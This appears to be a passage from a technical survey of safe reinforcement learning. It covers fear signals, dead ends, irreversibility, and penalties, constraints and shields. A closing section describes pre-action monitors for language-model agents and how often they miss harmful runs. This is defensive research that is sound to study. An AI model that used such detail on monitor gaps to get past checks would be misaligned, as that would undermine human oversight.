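The weight w (λ in the paper) multiplies the task reward, so it works in the opposite direction to the fear factor. A strong pulse means a calm driver, so the agent receives a reward for calm instead of a penalty for danger. At w = 0.25, a step with a predicted pulse of 0.8 adds 0.6 to the reward. This equals a fixed reward of 0.75 for surviving the step, minus a stress penalty of 0.15. The fixed reward removes the incentive to crash to escape the penalties, but it also rewards a car for doing nothing, and when w was low, the agents stayed safe by hardly moving.

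The researchers trained DQN agents to keep up their speed, travel far from the start or reach a goal. A collision ended the episode with a reward of −10. In all three tasks, agents learned faster from a mixture of the two rewards than from the task reward alone, and a w of around 0.25 worked best. They also became cautious about collisions sooner. By the formula, w = 0.25 reduces the collision penalty from 10 to 2.5, so the extra caution must have come from the pulse signal.

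A simpler explanation is that the network had only learned to measure the distance to the wall. To test this, McDuff and Kapoor replaced its output with 1 − exp(−distance), using exact distances from the simulator. The agent trained on the pulse signal earned more reward and had longer episodes than the one trained on this formula. This suggests that the signal contains useful information besides distance, but it rules out only one formula, which already gives 0.95 at a distance of three units and so hardly distinguishes between positions further away.

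In another experiment, the weight w of the pulse signal started at 1 and fell to 1/N by episode N. These agents had longer episodes than those with w fixed at 0.25, because they learned to avoid crashing before they learned to drive fast. By the hundredth episode, the pulse signal made up only 1% of the mixture, so the agent was almost a plain DQN. Human stress responses can therefore make early training safer, but a signal that fades this quickly can't prevent the agent from forgetting later.

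The label also measures stress, which isn't the same as danger. A driver can be calm because they haven't noticed a hazard, or tense in a narrow passage that is safe. Two of the four drivers found the task very stressful, and the other two found it only slightly stressful. The reported driving results come from the model trained on one driver's data, although McDuff and Kapoor say the other models gave similar results.

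### Fear-regularised driving

Self-aware guided exploration (SAGE), the driving system of Hu and colleagues, trains several models to predict what will happen after an action. Its fear signal is

F = βĉ + (1 − β)σ̂

where ĉ is the predicted probability of a safety violation, such as a collision, and σ̂ is the models' uncertainty. At β = 0.5, an action with a predicted risk of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.2 gets a fear score of 0.4. So does an action with a risk of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.6. SAGE can also simulate several steps ahead to detect dangers that take time to develop.

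The uncertainty term may miss some unfamiliar situations. It averages the standard deviations that the models predict, so it measures the predicted variability of the outcome rather than disagreement among the models. It can be low even when every model predicts a wrong outcome with a small standard deviation.

SAGE adds fear to *policy evaluation*, the step in which the agent estimates how good its current policy is. The target for an ordinary transition is

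y = r + γ [ min Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′, a′) ]

where the minimum is the lowest estimate from several Q-networks. Intrinsic fear uses a fixed λ once the phase-in is over, but SAGE adjusts it during training. If average fear is above a chosen level, λ rises, and if it is below that level, λ falls.

After a safety violation, the target is a large negative number, −c\*. Hu and colleagues adapt the bound of Thomas and colleagues to calculate how large c\* must be, but their derivation appears to contain an error. It subtracts the fear penalty from a run's return only once, although the penalty applies at every step. With rewards and fear scores between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, λ = 1 and failure at most 10 steps away, the published formula gives a c\* of about 12, while counting the penalty at every step gives about 121. The higher figure assumes maximum fear throughout a safe run, so a smaller value may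 work in practice, but the published one doesn't guarantee that safe runs are better than unsafe ones.

Whether SAGE has to experience accidents depends on how the designer defines the safety cost. In the Waymo tests, the car incurred a cost only when it crashed or left the road. In the tests with a small physical robot, the cost rose from 0 at one metre from the nearest obstacle to 1 at half a metre, so the robot could learn from near misses to predict danger.

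The largest comparison used 500 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, of which 100 were for testing. The researchers also created more dangerous versions, for example by making other cars cut in suddenly. The collision rates on the test scenes were:

| Method | Ordinary scenes | Dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% |

FNI-RL is an earlier driving method that also predicts fear. SAGE's average speed in the dangerous scenes was only about 5% lower than SAC's, so it didn't avoid collisions simply by driving slowly. In tests on a physical robot, SAGE reached the goal in all 80 trials, compared with 70 for HG-DAgger, which learns from human corrections, and 47 for SAC.

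It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the fear penalty. SAGE also hands control to an expert when fear is high, and then trains on what the expert did. In one simulated test, the cars switched to an unfamiliar route after 1,000 episodes, and SAGE's performance dropped less than the other methods' did. But its expert was a policy already trained on the new route, an advantage the other methods didn't have. None of the comparisons removes the fear penalty while keeping the expert.

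Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, suggest another reason FNI-RL might do worse. They argue that its fear score depends only on the current state, so it can't tell a harmless action from a dangerous one in the same traffic. SAGE's models take the action into account. *Brain-SAD* also predicts how nearby vehicles will move and uses the resulting fear signal to choose between an ordinary driving policy and an emergency one.

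## Dead ends and irreversible states

An agent in danger may still be able to escape. A robot vacuum can turn back from the tile beside the stairs, but not once it has tipped over the top step. A predictor that recognises the danger only after the vacuum has tipped is too late to prevent the fall.

### Definitions and hard cases

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian et al., 2021) defines a *dead end* as a state from which a bad outcome follows with probability 1, whatever the agent does. The bad outcome itself doesn't count as a dead end. From a *rescue state*, the agent can reach a good outcome with probability 1 if it chooses well at every step, but it can lose that guarantee by making a mistake.

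Hans and colleagues' supercritical states are a wider category than dead ends, because they include every state with some unavoidable risk. A patient with a 1% risk of death under the best possible care is in a supercritical state but not at a dead end.

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, call a state *reversible* if the agent has some chance of getting there from its starting states and some chance of getting back. Otherwise the state is *irreversible*. This definition doesn't mention harm. A danger state is different again, because it depends only on how few steps away a catastrophe is. The three terms often apply to the same state, but not always:

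| Situation | Danger state (k = 3)? | Dead end? | Irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on the tile beside the stairs | Yes | No | No |
| Robot tipping over the top step | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patient who looks stable but will die in two days under any treatment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Robot that has posted a letter through a letterbox | No | No | Yes |
| Car that has crashed but can reverse back onto the track | Yes | No | No |

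The letter is a finished task, so it is irreversible and good, while the crash is bad but reversible. The patient is the hardest case for a predictor because the patient is in total danger but nothing looks wrong yet.

Suppose such patients pass the point of no return 48 hours before death. A predictor trained to recognise the last 12 hours would learn to identify only patients whom nobody can save. It could be very accurate and still not help a doctor, who needs the warning while treatment can still save the patient. A fear radius that is too short causes the same problem. During training, though, a penalty for entering a dead end can still teach the agent to avoid the step that leads there.

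The definition of a dead end should also not depend on the agent's current skill. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that many safety methods are too cautious because they judge states by what the task policy would do there. They instead train a separate policy to minimise cost and ignore reward, and they count a state as a dead end if even that policy can't avoid failure from it.

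### Estimating unavoidable failure

In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues first studied dead ends as an obstacle to exploration. They use the term *bridge effect* for the problem of having many dead ends on the way to a distant reward. If each random move on a bridge is equally likely to go forward or over the side, an agent will complete a 20-step crossing about once in a million attempts.

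Their remedy is a condition called *security*, which limits how often the agent may try a risky action. If an action has a probability of at least p of leading to a dead end or immediate failure, the agent may choose it at most 1 − p of the time. To apply this rule without knowing the probabilities, the agent learns an extra value function. The 2021 paper uses two:

- Q_D comes from a task with a reward of −1 for reaching a bad outcome and 0 for everything else.
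- Q_R comes from a task with a reward of +1 for reaching a good outcome and 0 for everything else.

Neither task uses discounting, so a death 100 steps away counts in full. As a result, −Q_D(s, a) is the probability that a bad outcome follows action a even if every later choice is optimal. Q_R(s, a) is the highest achievable probability of a good outcome after action a.

For example, suppose a treatment has a 10% chance of killing the patient at once, a 50% chance of leading to a dead end, and a 10% chance that the patient avoids both but dies later despite the best care. Then Q_D is −0.7. Fatemi and colleagues prove that choosing each action with probability at most 1 + Q_D satisfies the security condition. This limits the treatment's probability to 30%, which is stricter than the 40% limit the condition requires.

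The condition is still a weak form of safety, because it lets an agent choose an action 90% of the time even if that action leads to a dead end 10% of the time. The condition can also be impossible to meet. If there are only two treatments and each leads to a dead end 60% of the time, the agent may choose each at most 40% of the time, so it has no permitted choice for the remaining 20%.

At a dead end, Q_D is exactly −1 for every action and Q_R is 0. If every run ends in either a good or a bad outcome, the correct values satisfy Q_R = 1 + Q_D, so Q_R adds no information beyond Q_D. But learned estimates contain errors, and a separately trained second network provides a check on them. The method therefore flags a state or treatment only when both estimates cross their thresholds.

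A small grid called Life-Gate shows how this works. The agent observes only its own position and can move in four directions or stay put. Over much of the grid, a drift has a 40% chance at each step of pushing it one square to the right instead. If it enters the dead-end zone, it moves right with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays put, whatever action it chooses, until it reaches a "death gate". From ten squares away, this takes about 14 steps on average. A fear model with a radius of 5 would label only the last five steps as dangerous, all inside the zone. Q_D has no fixed radius, because its low values spread backwards through the zone to the squares where the agent still has a choice.

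The researchers stopped training before the values had fully converged. Thresholds of −0.7 for the first function and 0.7 for the second still separated most dead ends from the other squares, with a few errors. A threshold of −0.2 for the first function gave an earlier warning.

### Sepsis patients in intensive care

Fatemi and colleagues then applied the method to records from one Boston medical centre, covering 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. They divided each stay into four-hour steps, with 44 measurements and patient details at each step. The 25 possible treatments combined five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. One network summarised the patient's history as a state, and two more estimated Q_D and Q_R. Because deaths were rare, every training batch of 64 steps included two final steps from patients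 who had died. Like intrinsic fear's danger buffer, this keeps failures in the training data but may make the risk estimates too high.

A red flag required an estimated risk of death above 25% and an estimated chance of recovery below 75%. For treatments, the researchers used the values of the treatment the doctors had given. For states, they used the median over all 25 treatments, because the highest value was more likely to be an error. On the fifth of patients kept for testing, the method raised red flags at these rates:

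| Time before the end of the stay | State, patients who died | Treatment, patients who died | State, survivors | Treatment, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 24 hours | 10.6% | 12.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 4 hours | 22.0% | 20.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The test group had 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived, so the state flags at four hours correspond to about 62 correct warnings and 8 false ones. The method rarely raised false alarms, but it missed more than three quarters of the deaths.

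The false alarm rates make the flags look more accurate than they are, because four hours before discharge most survivors were nearly well enough to leave. The length of time under a red flag is a fairer comparison, since it covers the whole stay. About a third of the patients who died spent eight hours or more under a red flag, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

The researchers conclude that dead ends exist among these patients, but the data don't establish that. An estimated 25% risk of death under a middling treatment is far from certain death under every treatment, and the records contain only the treatments that doctors gave. Some patients also died after they or their families had decided to stop treatment. A closer analysis covered 151 patients with long enough records around their first red or yellow flag (a yellow flag has looser thresholds), and 77 of them survived. The flags are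 better evidence of a worsening condition that doctors may still be able to treat. The estimates began to fall four to eight hours before the first flag.

The networks also rated many of the treatments given as worse than the safest fifth of the options. This doesn't show that the treatments did harm, because doctors give stronger drugs to sicker patients, and the ratings may reflect risk from the illness rather than the drug. Fatemi and colleagues leave the question of causation to future work, and they didn't test the method at another hospital or have clinicians review its warnings.

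### Finding the point of no return

A death is easy to see in the records, but a robot arm that has pushed a mug out of reach can keep moving for hours without any sign of failure. Xie and colleagues designed *proactive agent interventions* (PAINT) for this problem. The agent learns to recognise and avoid irreversible states, and it requests help from a person when it predicts that it is stuck.

A person provides the labels, but this takes little work. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so each run has at most one turning point, which the person can find by *binary search*. In a run of 1,000 steps, they first check whether the state at step 500 is reversible. If it is, any turning point must come later, so they check step 750 next. Each label halves the range, so 10 labels are enough instead of 1,000.

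PAINT then replaces the reward for every move into an irreversible state with R_min − ε, where R_min is the lowest ordinary reward and ε is a small positive number. The agent can't leave by itself, so it would receive this reward forever, and the total is

(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

With R_min = 0, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, getting stuck is worth −10. In a deterministic task, any move to a reversible state is worth at least ε more than getting stuck, under any policy. The move earns at least R_min, and whatever follows can't be worse than being stuck.

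This penalty can be tiny, whereas Thomas and colleagues' penalty grows exponentially with the delay before failure. PAINT has no such delay because its labels mark the moment when the harm becomes permanent. Setting H = 0 in Thomas and colleagues' formula gives the same condition. The guarantee is much weaker when outcomes are random. At γ = 0.99, it covers a bad action only if the action leads to a reversible state less than 1% of the time.

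The published settings don't match the theory. They set ε to 0 for two tasks and −0.1 for the other two. A value of −0.1 would give the agent a reward of 0.1 per step for being stuck, in tasks where most ordinary steps give no reward, so it is probably a sign error.

A classifier trained on the labels estimates whether new states are reversible. When its score falls below 0.5, the agent usually takes a few hundred random actions to collect more examples and then asks for a reset. The person resets the task and labels the latest run at the same time. Xie and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks:

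| Task | What the agent can't undo | Labels | Resets requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Falling into a trench | 3,260 | None (fixed resets every 500 steps) |
| Moving a mug | Dropping it out of reach | 1,021 | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | Dropping it off the table | 2,083 | 124 |
| Running at a set speed | Landing on its back | 8,748 | About 750 |

In the mug and peg tasks, the agent asked for help about once every 25,000 steps, up to 15 times less often than earlier methods. In the running task, it needed about as many resets as a version that received a correct label for each of its three million steps.

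The mug agent's extra help included demonstrations and 1,000 ready-made examples of irreversible states, so the label count understates the information it received. One wrong answer during binary search can also mislabel a long stretch of a run. When 20% of the labels in the trenches were wrong, the maze agent succeeded only 60% of the time, even though it asked about ten neighbouring states and took the majority answer.

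By the end of training, the maze classifier scored almost everything except the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could easily have left. Xie and colleagues see this as useful because it narrows the agent's search, but it would hinder the agent if the goal moved. The opposite error is more serious, because if the classifier scores an unfamiliar irreversible state as reversible, the agent gets stuck and doesn't ask for help.

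### Learning reversibility from the order of events

Some irreversible changes can be recognised without labels. In any recording of a vase breaking, the whole vase comes before the pieces. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret et al., 2021) trains a network to tell which of two states from the same run came first. If a robot moves freely between the hall and the kitchen, each room comes first about half the time. If one state always comes before the other, the change between them is probably irreversible.

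An action's *degree of reversibility* is the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to the state where the agent took it. A score estimated from the order of events reflects only the policy that produced the data. A high score therefore guarantees that the action is reversible to some degree, but a low score doesn't prove that it is irreversible. For example, if a robot always cleans the kitchen before the bedroom, moving from the kitchen to the bedroom will look irreversible in the data, even though the robot could go back at any time.

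Grinsztajn and colleagues use the score either to penalise actions that look irreversible or to reject them before the agent acts. On Cart-Pole, agents learned to keep the pole up without any task reward, because a dropped pole can't be raised again. In a grid where walking on grass ruins it, they learned to stay on the path. The penalty also helped in Sokoban, a puzzle where the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there.

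In Xie and colleagues' own tasks, the penalty version needed many more resets than PAINT. A few thousand human labels were more useful than a large amount of unlabelled experience.

### Undoing a bad step

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, estimate reversibility with a simple tally. After each action, their agent checks whether it returns to the same state within K steps, and it keeps a running average of the answers, Φ(s, a). The reward becomes

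r′ = r − λ(1 − Φ(s, a))

so an action that the agent always comes back from costs nothing, and one that it never comes back from costs λ. The second part of the method is a *rollback*. If a step turns out much worse than expected, the system puts the agent back in its previous state.

They tested this with tabular Q-learning on two small tasks. One is the textbook cliff grid, where a fall costs 100 and sends the agent back to the start. In the other, Taxi, the agent collects and delivers a passenger on a 5 × 5 grid, and each illegal pick-up or drop-off costs 10. These are averages per episode:

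| Agent | Cliff: reward | Cliff: falls | Taxi: reward | Taxi: illegal actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | −399.8 | 2.21 | −1,652.9 | 110.2 |
| Reversibility penalty only | −427.5 | 2.38 | −1,686.1 | 111.8 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 | 0.03 |
| Full method | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 | 0.07 |

The penalty made results slightly worse, and the rollback produced all of the improvement. In all six pairs of agents that differed only in whether they had the penalty, the one with the penalty earned less.

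The likely reason is that Φ measures whether the agent actually came back rather than whether it was able to. With K = 2, an agent heading steadily for the goal never returns to the same square in time, so its useful steps get the same low score as a fall. Moving back and forth incurs no extra penalty. Grinsztajn and colleagues' warning about habits also applies here.

The published totals for rollback add up only if the agent loses no reward for a step that the system undoes. In Taxi, the full method undid 111.5 steps per episode, close to the 110.2 illegal actions of plain Q-learning. The agent probably attempted illegal actions about as often as plain Q-learning did, but lost no reward for them. Both agents also took nearly 700 steps per episode, while a trained agent needs a few dozen at most. This suggests that each of the 100,000 episodes started with an untrained agent, so the experiment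 provides little evidence about behaviour after long training.

The method is also hard to apply outside such tasks. Checking whether the agent has returned to the same state is easy in a table of at most 500 states but much harder with camera images. Rollback also needs a way to restore the previous state. A simulator can do this, but a real robot that falls down the stairs can't be returned to its state before the fall, so rollback can't undo accidents that are truly irreversible.

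### Penalising permanent change

Penalising irreversibility is attractive because designers don't have to list the possible disasters in advance. For example, a robot would avoid breaking a vase even if its designer never thought of vases, provided the robot has learned that broken things stay broken.

However, the robot vacuum's job is itself irreversible, because it can't put dust back on the floor. If cleaning a dusty tile earns a reward of 1 and every permanent change carries a penalty of λ = 2, the robot will leave the dust and drive only on clean tiles. At λ = 0.5 it will clean, but it will also break the vase to reach two dusty tiles behind it, for a net gain of 0.5. If there are ten dusty tiles behind the vase, the robot will clean the rest of the flat and spare the vase only if λ is between about 0.91 and 1. Sokoban has the same problem when a box's target is in a corner, because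 pushing the box onto the target is as irreversible as pushing it into the wrong corner.

PAINT avoids this conflict by assuming that the best policy never needs to enter an irreversible state. This assumption holds for the peg task, because the robot can pull the peg out again and practise, but not for a task like posting a letter, which can't be undone. Penalising irreversibility also doesn't prevent reversible harm. In the cliff grid, for example, the agent loses 100 points when it falls but can walk back to where it was.

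Dead-end methods don't penalise an agent for finishing its task, since they count only bad outcomes, but someone has to specify those outcomes. For a robot with a narrow job, it may be easier to list the permanent changes that are allowed and penalise the rest. A robot vacuum would be allowed only to remove dust, but for a household robot that cooks, repairs things and throws out rubbish, the list would be almost as hard to write as a list of disasters.

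## Penalising, constraining and blocking compared

A designer can use a danger score in three ways. The agent can subtract the score from its reward, as in intrinsic fear. It can maximise reward while keeping the total danger below a limit, called a *constraint*. Or a blocker can check each action and stop any that score too high.

### One tile, three uses

Suppose the robot vacuum is on the landing, and the last dusty tile in the flat is beside the top step. Cleaning that tile is worth 1 and carries a 30% risk of a fall. Consider three designs:

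- **Penalty:** the robot subtracts 5 times the predicted risk from its reward.
- **Constraint:** the robot's average predicted risk must stay at or below 5% per cleaning run.
- **Block:** the robot can't make any move with a predicted risk above 10%.

The table shows what each robot does when the prediction is correct, when it misses the danger, and when it is a false alarm because someone has put a gate across the stairs.

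| Predicted risk | Real risk | Penalty | Constraint | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | Leaves the tile | Cleans it on one run in six | Never cleans it |
| 1% | 30% | Cleans it every time | Cleans it every time | Cleans it every time |
| 30% | 0% | Leaves the tile | Cleans it on one run in six | Never cleans it |

When the prediction is correct, the main difference is whether a large reward can outweigh the danger. If the dust were worth 10, the robot with the penalty would clean the tile, because 10 − 5 × 0.3 = 8.5. The other two robots would behave as before.

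All three designs rely on the same score, so they all fail when the predictor misses the danger. False alarms are hardest to correct with a block, because the robot never visits the flagged tile. The constrained robot still visits it on one run in six, and the penalised robot may reach it through a random move.

### Constraints and the Lagrange multiplier

Constrained reinforcement learning, which MICE uses, treats the task as a *constrained Markov decision process*. The aim is to

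maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected return of policy π, J_c is its expected total cost and d is the budget. Suppose a catastrophe costs 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else has a cost. Without discounting, J_c is then the probability of a catastrophe, so d = 0.05 allows one in every 20 runs.

A common way to enforce the limit is with a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ. The agent maximises

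J_r(π) − λ [J_c(π) − d]

and λ changes during training by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η [J_c(π) − d])

where η is a step size. The agent can't change λd, so in practice it maximises reward minus λ times cost. The multiplier is therefore a penalty that rises while the agent is over its budget and falls while it is under.

Cleaning the dusty tile is worthwhile as long as λ is below 1/0.3, or about 3.33. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 1 and λ changes after every run, using the average cost of the robot's current policy. At first the robot cleans the tile, so λ rises by 0.25 a run. After 14 runs λ reaches 3.5, and the robot stops. λ then falls by 0.05 a run until it drops below 3.33 and the robot cleans the tile again. From then on, the robot cleans the tile on one run in six, for an average risk of exactly 5%.

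However, each policy in this cycle either always cleans the tile or never does. If training ends at the wrong moment, the final policy has a 30% risk on every run. Massiani and colleagues found this problem with fixed penalties, and the multiplier solves it only on average.

A constraint makes the tolerated risk explicit, which is the best argument for using one. An owner or regulator can question a limit of one fall in 20 runs, but would struggle to judge whether λ = 40 is acceptable. The limit also keeps its meaning when the rewards change. If the dust were worth 10, the multiplier would rise to about 33, whereas a fixed penalty of 5 would no longer deter the robot. If J_c comes from counting actual falls, λ also adjusts for dangers that the predictor missed.

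The drawback is that λ usually starts low and rises only after the agent exceeds its budget. λ also falls during long safe periods, which weakens the penalty when the agent may be forgetting the danger. With a budget of zero, λ never falls, but it grows with every accident.

### How a safety critic learns

To stay within a budget, an agent needs an estimate of its future risk, which often comes from a safety critic. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one with the recursive rule

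Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ_safe E[ Q_safe(s′, a′) ]

where I(s) is 1 if state s is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the policy's next action. An unsafe state scores 1. Any other state scores the average risk of what comes next, reduced slightly by the discount factor γ_safe. The critic trains much like a Q-network, but averages over the policy's possible next actions, as Expected SARSA does.

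This differs from classifying the last k steps before a catastrophe, because the critic can combine information from different runs. Suppose the robot goes from the hall to the landing on ten runs and turns back safely each time. On ten other runs it starts on the landing, and on five of those it falls at the next move. A classifier gives the hall a score of 0, because no run that passed through it ended in a fall. With γ_safe = 1, the critic gives the landing a score of 0.25, for 5 falls in 20 visits, and gives the hall the same score because the hall leads to the landing. If the risk on the landing doesn't depend on where the robot came from, the critic's estimate for the hall is better.

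The critic also has no fixed cut-off such as k. But its errors can spread from one state to another, as in Q-learning, and discounting makes distant dangers look smaller.

The score also depends on the policy. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a critic trained on all past data can be too pessimistic, because the early policy often followed a safe action with a dangerous one. They therefore train the critic on a policy that can't choose any action the critic scores above a threshold. The score then measures the risk for an agent with this block in place, so it may be too low for an agent without one.

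Their agents first practised where failures were tolerable, then learned a new task with both a block and a Lagrange multiplier. They failed far fewer times than standard agents in simulations of navigation, four-legged walking and object handling with a robot hand.

The critic that Ju and colleagues described in October 2026 goes back to fixed labels. Each step of a run gets the label "safe" if the robot doesn't fall within the next H steps. Failures further away count for less in training. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. At 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious.

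The researchers compared it with a predictor modelled on SafeFall, an earlier system for humanoid robots, which learns to recognise only the last tenth of a second before a fall:

| Terrain | Predictor | Average warning | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Ju and colleagues | 30 steps | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| Flat | SafeFall | 12 steps | 16.8% | 1.6% |
| Uneven | Ju and colleagues | 25 steps | 17.6% | 6.1% |
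| Uneven | SafeFall | 17 steps | 24.8% | 1.3% |

The new critic gave earlier warnings and missed fewer falls, but it also raised more false alarms. The exact rates are doubtful because the reported accuracy on flat ground is 62%, while error rates of 8.0% and 7.4% imply an accuracy of at least 92%.

### What happens when a block steps in

A method that blocks an action must supply another in its place. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains two policies. The *task policy* maximises reward and ignores safety. If the safety critic rates the risk of its proposed action above a threshold, a *recovery policy*, trained only to reduce risk, acts instead. The critic first learns from recorded failures, so the robot needs fewer accidents of its own. The method's ratio of successes to failures was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, and 3 times on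 a physical robot. The five rival methods combined reward and safety in a single policy, through constraints or penalties.

The task policy trains as if its own action had produced the recovery action's outcome. If it proposes stepping off the landing and the recovery policy moves the robot back to the hall, the task policy learns that stepping off the landing leads to the hall. It may stop proposing the step because the step earns no reward, but it never learns that the step is dangerous, so the robot could fall if the block were removed.

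Ju and colleagues adjust the robot's action instead of replacing it. Their filter changes the joint commands in the direction that most improves predicted safety, and only as far as necessary. Training also penalises the gap between the proposed and corrected commands, so the policy gradually learns to need less correction.

A block can also enforce a budget. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious policy that already meets the limit. A new policy explores, but the cautious one takes over if

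cost so far + pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost ≥ d

The estimate assumes that the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. If the budget is 5, the cost so far is 3 and the estimate is 2.5, the cautious policy takes over because the total of 5.5 exceeds the budget. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this rule keeps the expected cost within budget throughout training. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the learned model's uncertainty estimates are correct. On a real remote-controlled race car, the method obtained about twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within budget during training.

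A block still works after the policy has forgotten the danger, which is the strongest argument for using one. In Pong, HIRL's blocker stopped every catastrophe even though the agent kept attempting them. But the blocker must not forget the danger either, and it can fail in states unlike its training data. It must also act before catastrophe becomes unavoidable.

The advantage of a penalty is that it changes what the policy prefers. After training, the designer can remove the predictor, and the robot needs no extra computation or replacement actions. Because the agent learns to value dangerous routes less, it can also turn away well before a block would take effect. With a block alone, the robot may keep returning to the landing. But if training continues, the agent can forget what it learned from the penalty, as HIRL's penalty-only agents seem to have done.

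### A comparison in a simulated city

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, tested fixed penalties, a Lagrange multiplier and a *shield*, a safety layer that blocks risky choices or makes them less likely. Their agent chooses between *options*, which are behaviours lasting several steps, such as driving to the next junction on the left. A set of rules gives the probability that each single step is safe. A critic then learns the probability that the whole option is safe, using the target

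y = p(s, a) [ β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) P(s′, o) ]

where p(s, a) is the safety of the current step, β(s′) is the chance that option o ends in the next state, and P(s′, o) is the critic's estimate for the rest of the option. Three steps that are each 90% safe give an option that is 73% safe. This score doesn't depend on how the agent chooses between options, so the critic can learn from data that any earlier policy collected.

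The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each option by the option's safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the policy assigns probability 0.8 to a route that is 10% safe and 0.2 to one that is 90% safe. After shielding, the probabilities are 0.31 and 0.69. The dangerous route is less likely but still possible, so the shield is weaker than a block.

On the larger of two maps, the agent had to take a long detour around a military zone, and around pedestrians during school hours. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, and any violation ended the episode. When the critic learned at the same time as the policy, the shielded agent had 87% fewer violations than an agent with no safety method and 83% fewer than one with a Lagrange multiplier. With a critic trained in advance, violations were close to zero. The approximate figures below follow from these percentages:

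| Method | Reached the goal? | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| No safety method | Yes | About 1,000 |
| Fixed penalty, six sizes from 0.1 to 1 | No | 139 to 147 |
| Lagrange multiplier, chosen settings | Yes | 773 |
| Shield, critic learned during training | Yes | About 130 |

The fixed penalties kept violations about as low as the shield did, but the agent never learned to reach the goal, probably because it met the penalties long before it found the distant reward. When the multiplier changed in small steps, the agent reached the goal but had around 800 violations. With the largest steps and a tight limit, it had 200 to 270 violations but never reached the goal.

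The smaller map was easier, and every method reached the goal. The shield with a critic learned during training had 79% fewer violations than the best fixed penalty, 80% fewer than the multiplier, and 75% fewer than a shield that looked only one step ahead. On this map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move, so it often couldn't stop in time if it noticed a pedestrian at the last moment.

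These results are good evidence for looking several steps ahead, but they don't show that shielding is better than penalising predicted danger. The shield had correct safety rules and perfect sensors, while the penalised and constrained agents had to learn from their violations. Subtracting the same critic's score from the reward would have made the comparison fairer, but Ascari and colleagues didn't test this.

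### Risk prediction for language-model agents

Language models now act as agents that edit files, send messages and run code, and some of their mistakes cannot be undone. Of the three methods below, two check actions before they run, and the third changes how training treats rare bad outcomes. None of them subtracts predicted danger from reward.

In *SAFEPRED*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to predict an action's immediate and later effects. For example, an agent that upgrades a computer's main copy of Python to run one project might break other programs that depend on it. The second model compares its predictions with a list of safety rules. If the risk is too high, the system rejects the action, explains why and asks for another.

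On OS-Harm, a test of agents that operate a computer, this raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules from 87% to 99%. The success rate also rose from 22% to 35%, probably because the agent received advice as well as refusals. The agent used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. On the tasks with delayed risks, the agent already followed the rules 93% of the time without protection, so there was little room for improvement.

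*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller predictor that takes about 25 milliseconds per check. It can let an action pass, hold it or block it. One of its two scores estimates whether the action is harmful in itself, and the other whether the agent is moving towards harm. The training labels for the second score fall smoothly from 1 as the harmful step gets further away, like a fear radius with a gradual edge.

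On SafetyDrift, where harm builds up over several steps, DreamGuard flagged 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps before the first harmful action. It falsely flagged 3.7% of safe runs. All the published rates for this comparison are multiples of 1/27, so there were probably only 27 runs of each kind and one false alarm. In a live test with GPT-5.1, DreamGuard's safety rate was 73%, and the agent kept 90% of its usefulness on ordinary tasks.

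The training method is *tail-aware post-training* (TAP), which Dong, Shi and colleagues propose in *TAP* (2026) as a replacement for GRPO. GRPO, a common way to train language models by reinforcement learning, samples a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. This scaling makes it hard to deter rare harm with a larger penalty. If seven of eight attempts earn the same reward and one is harmful, the harmful attempt gets a score of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000.

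TAP keeps the standardised rewards but gives each attempt a weight that grows exponentially as its reward falls, so the worst attempts dominate the update. There is no danger predictor and no block. Dong and colleagues tested it on tasks where acting immediately is usually fine but occasionally causes irreversible harm, and where checking first costs a little reward. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on their SafeTask benchmark:

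| Training | Harm when a hazard was present | Tasks completed when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 96.7% |
| GRPO | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GRPO, penalties 8 times larger | 94.3% | 99.4% |
| GRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 99.0% |

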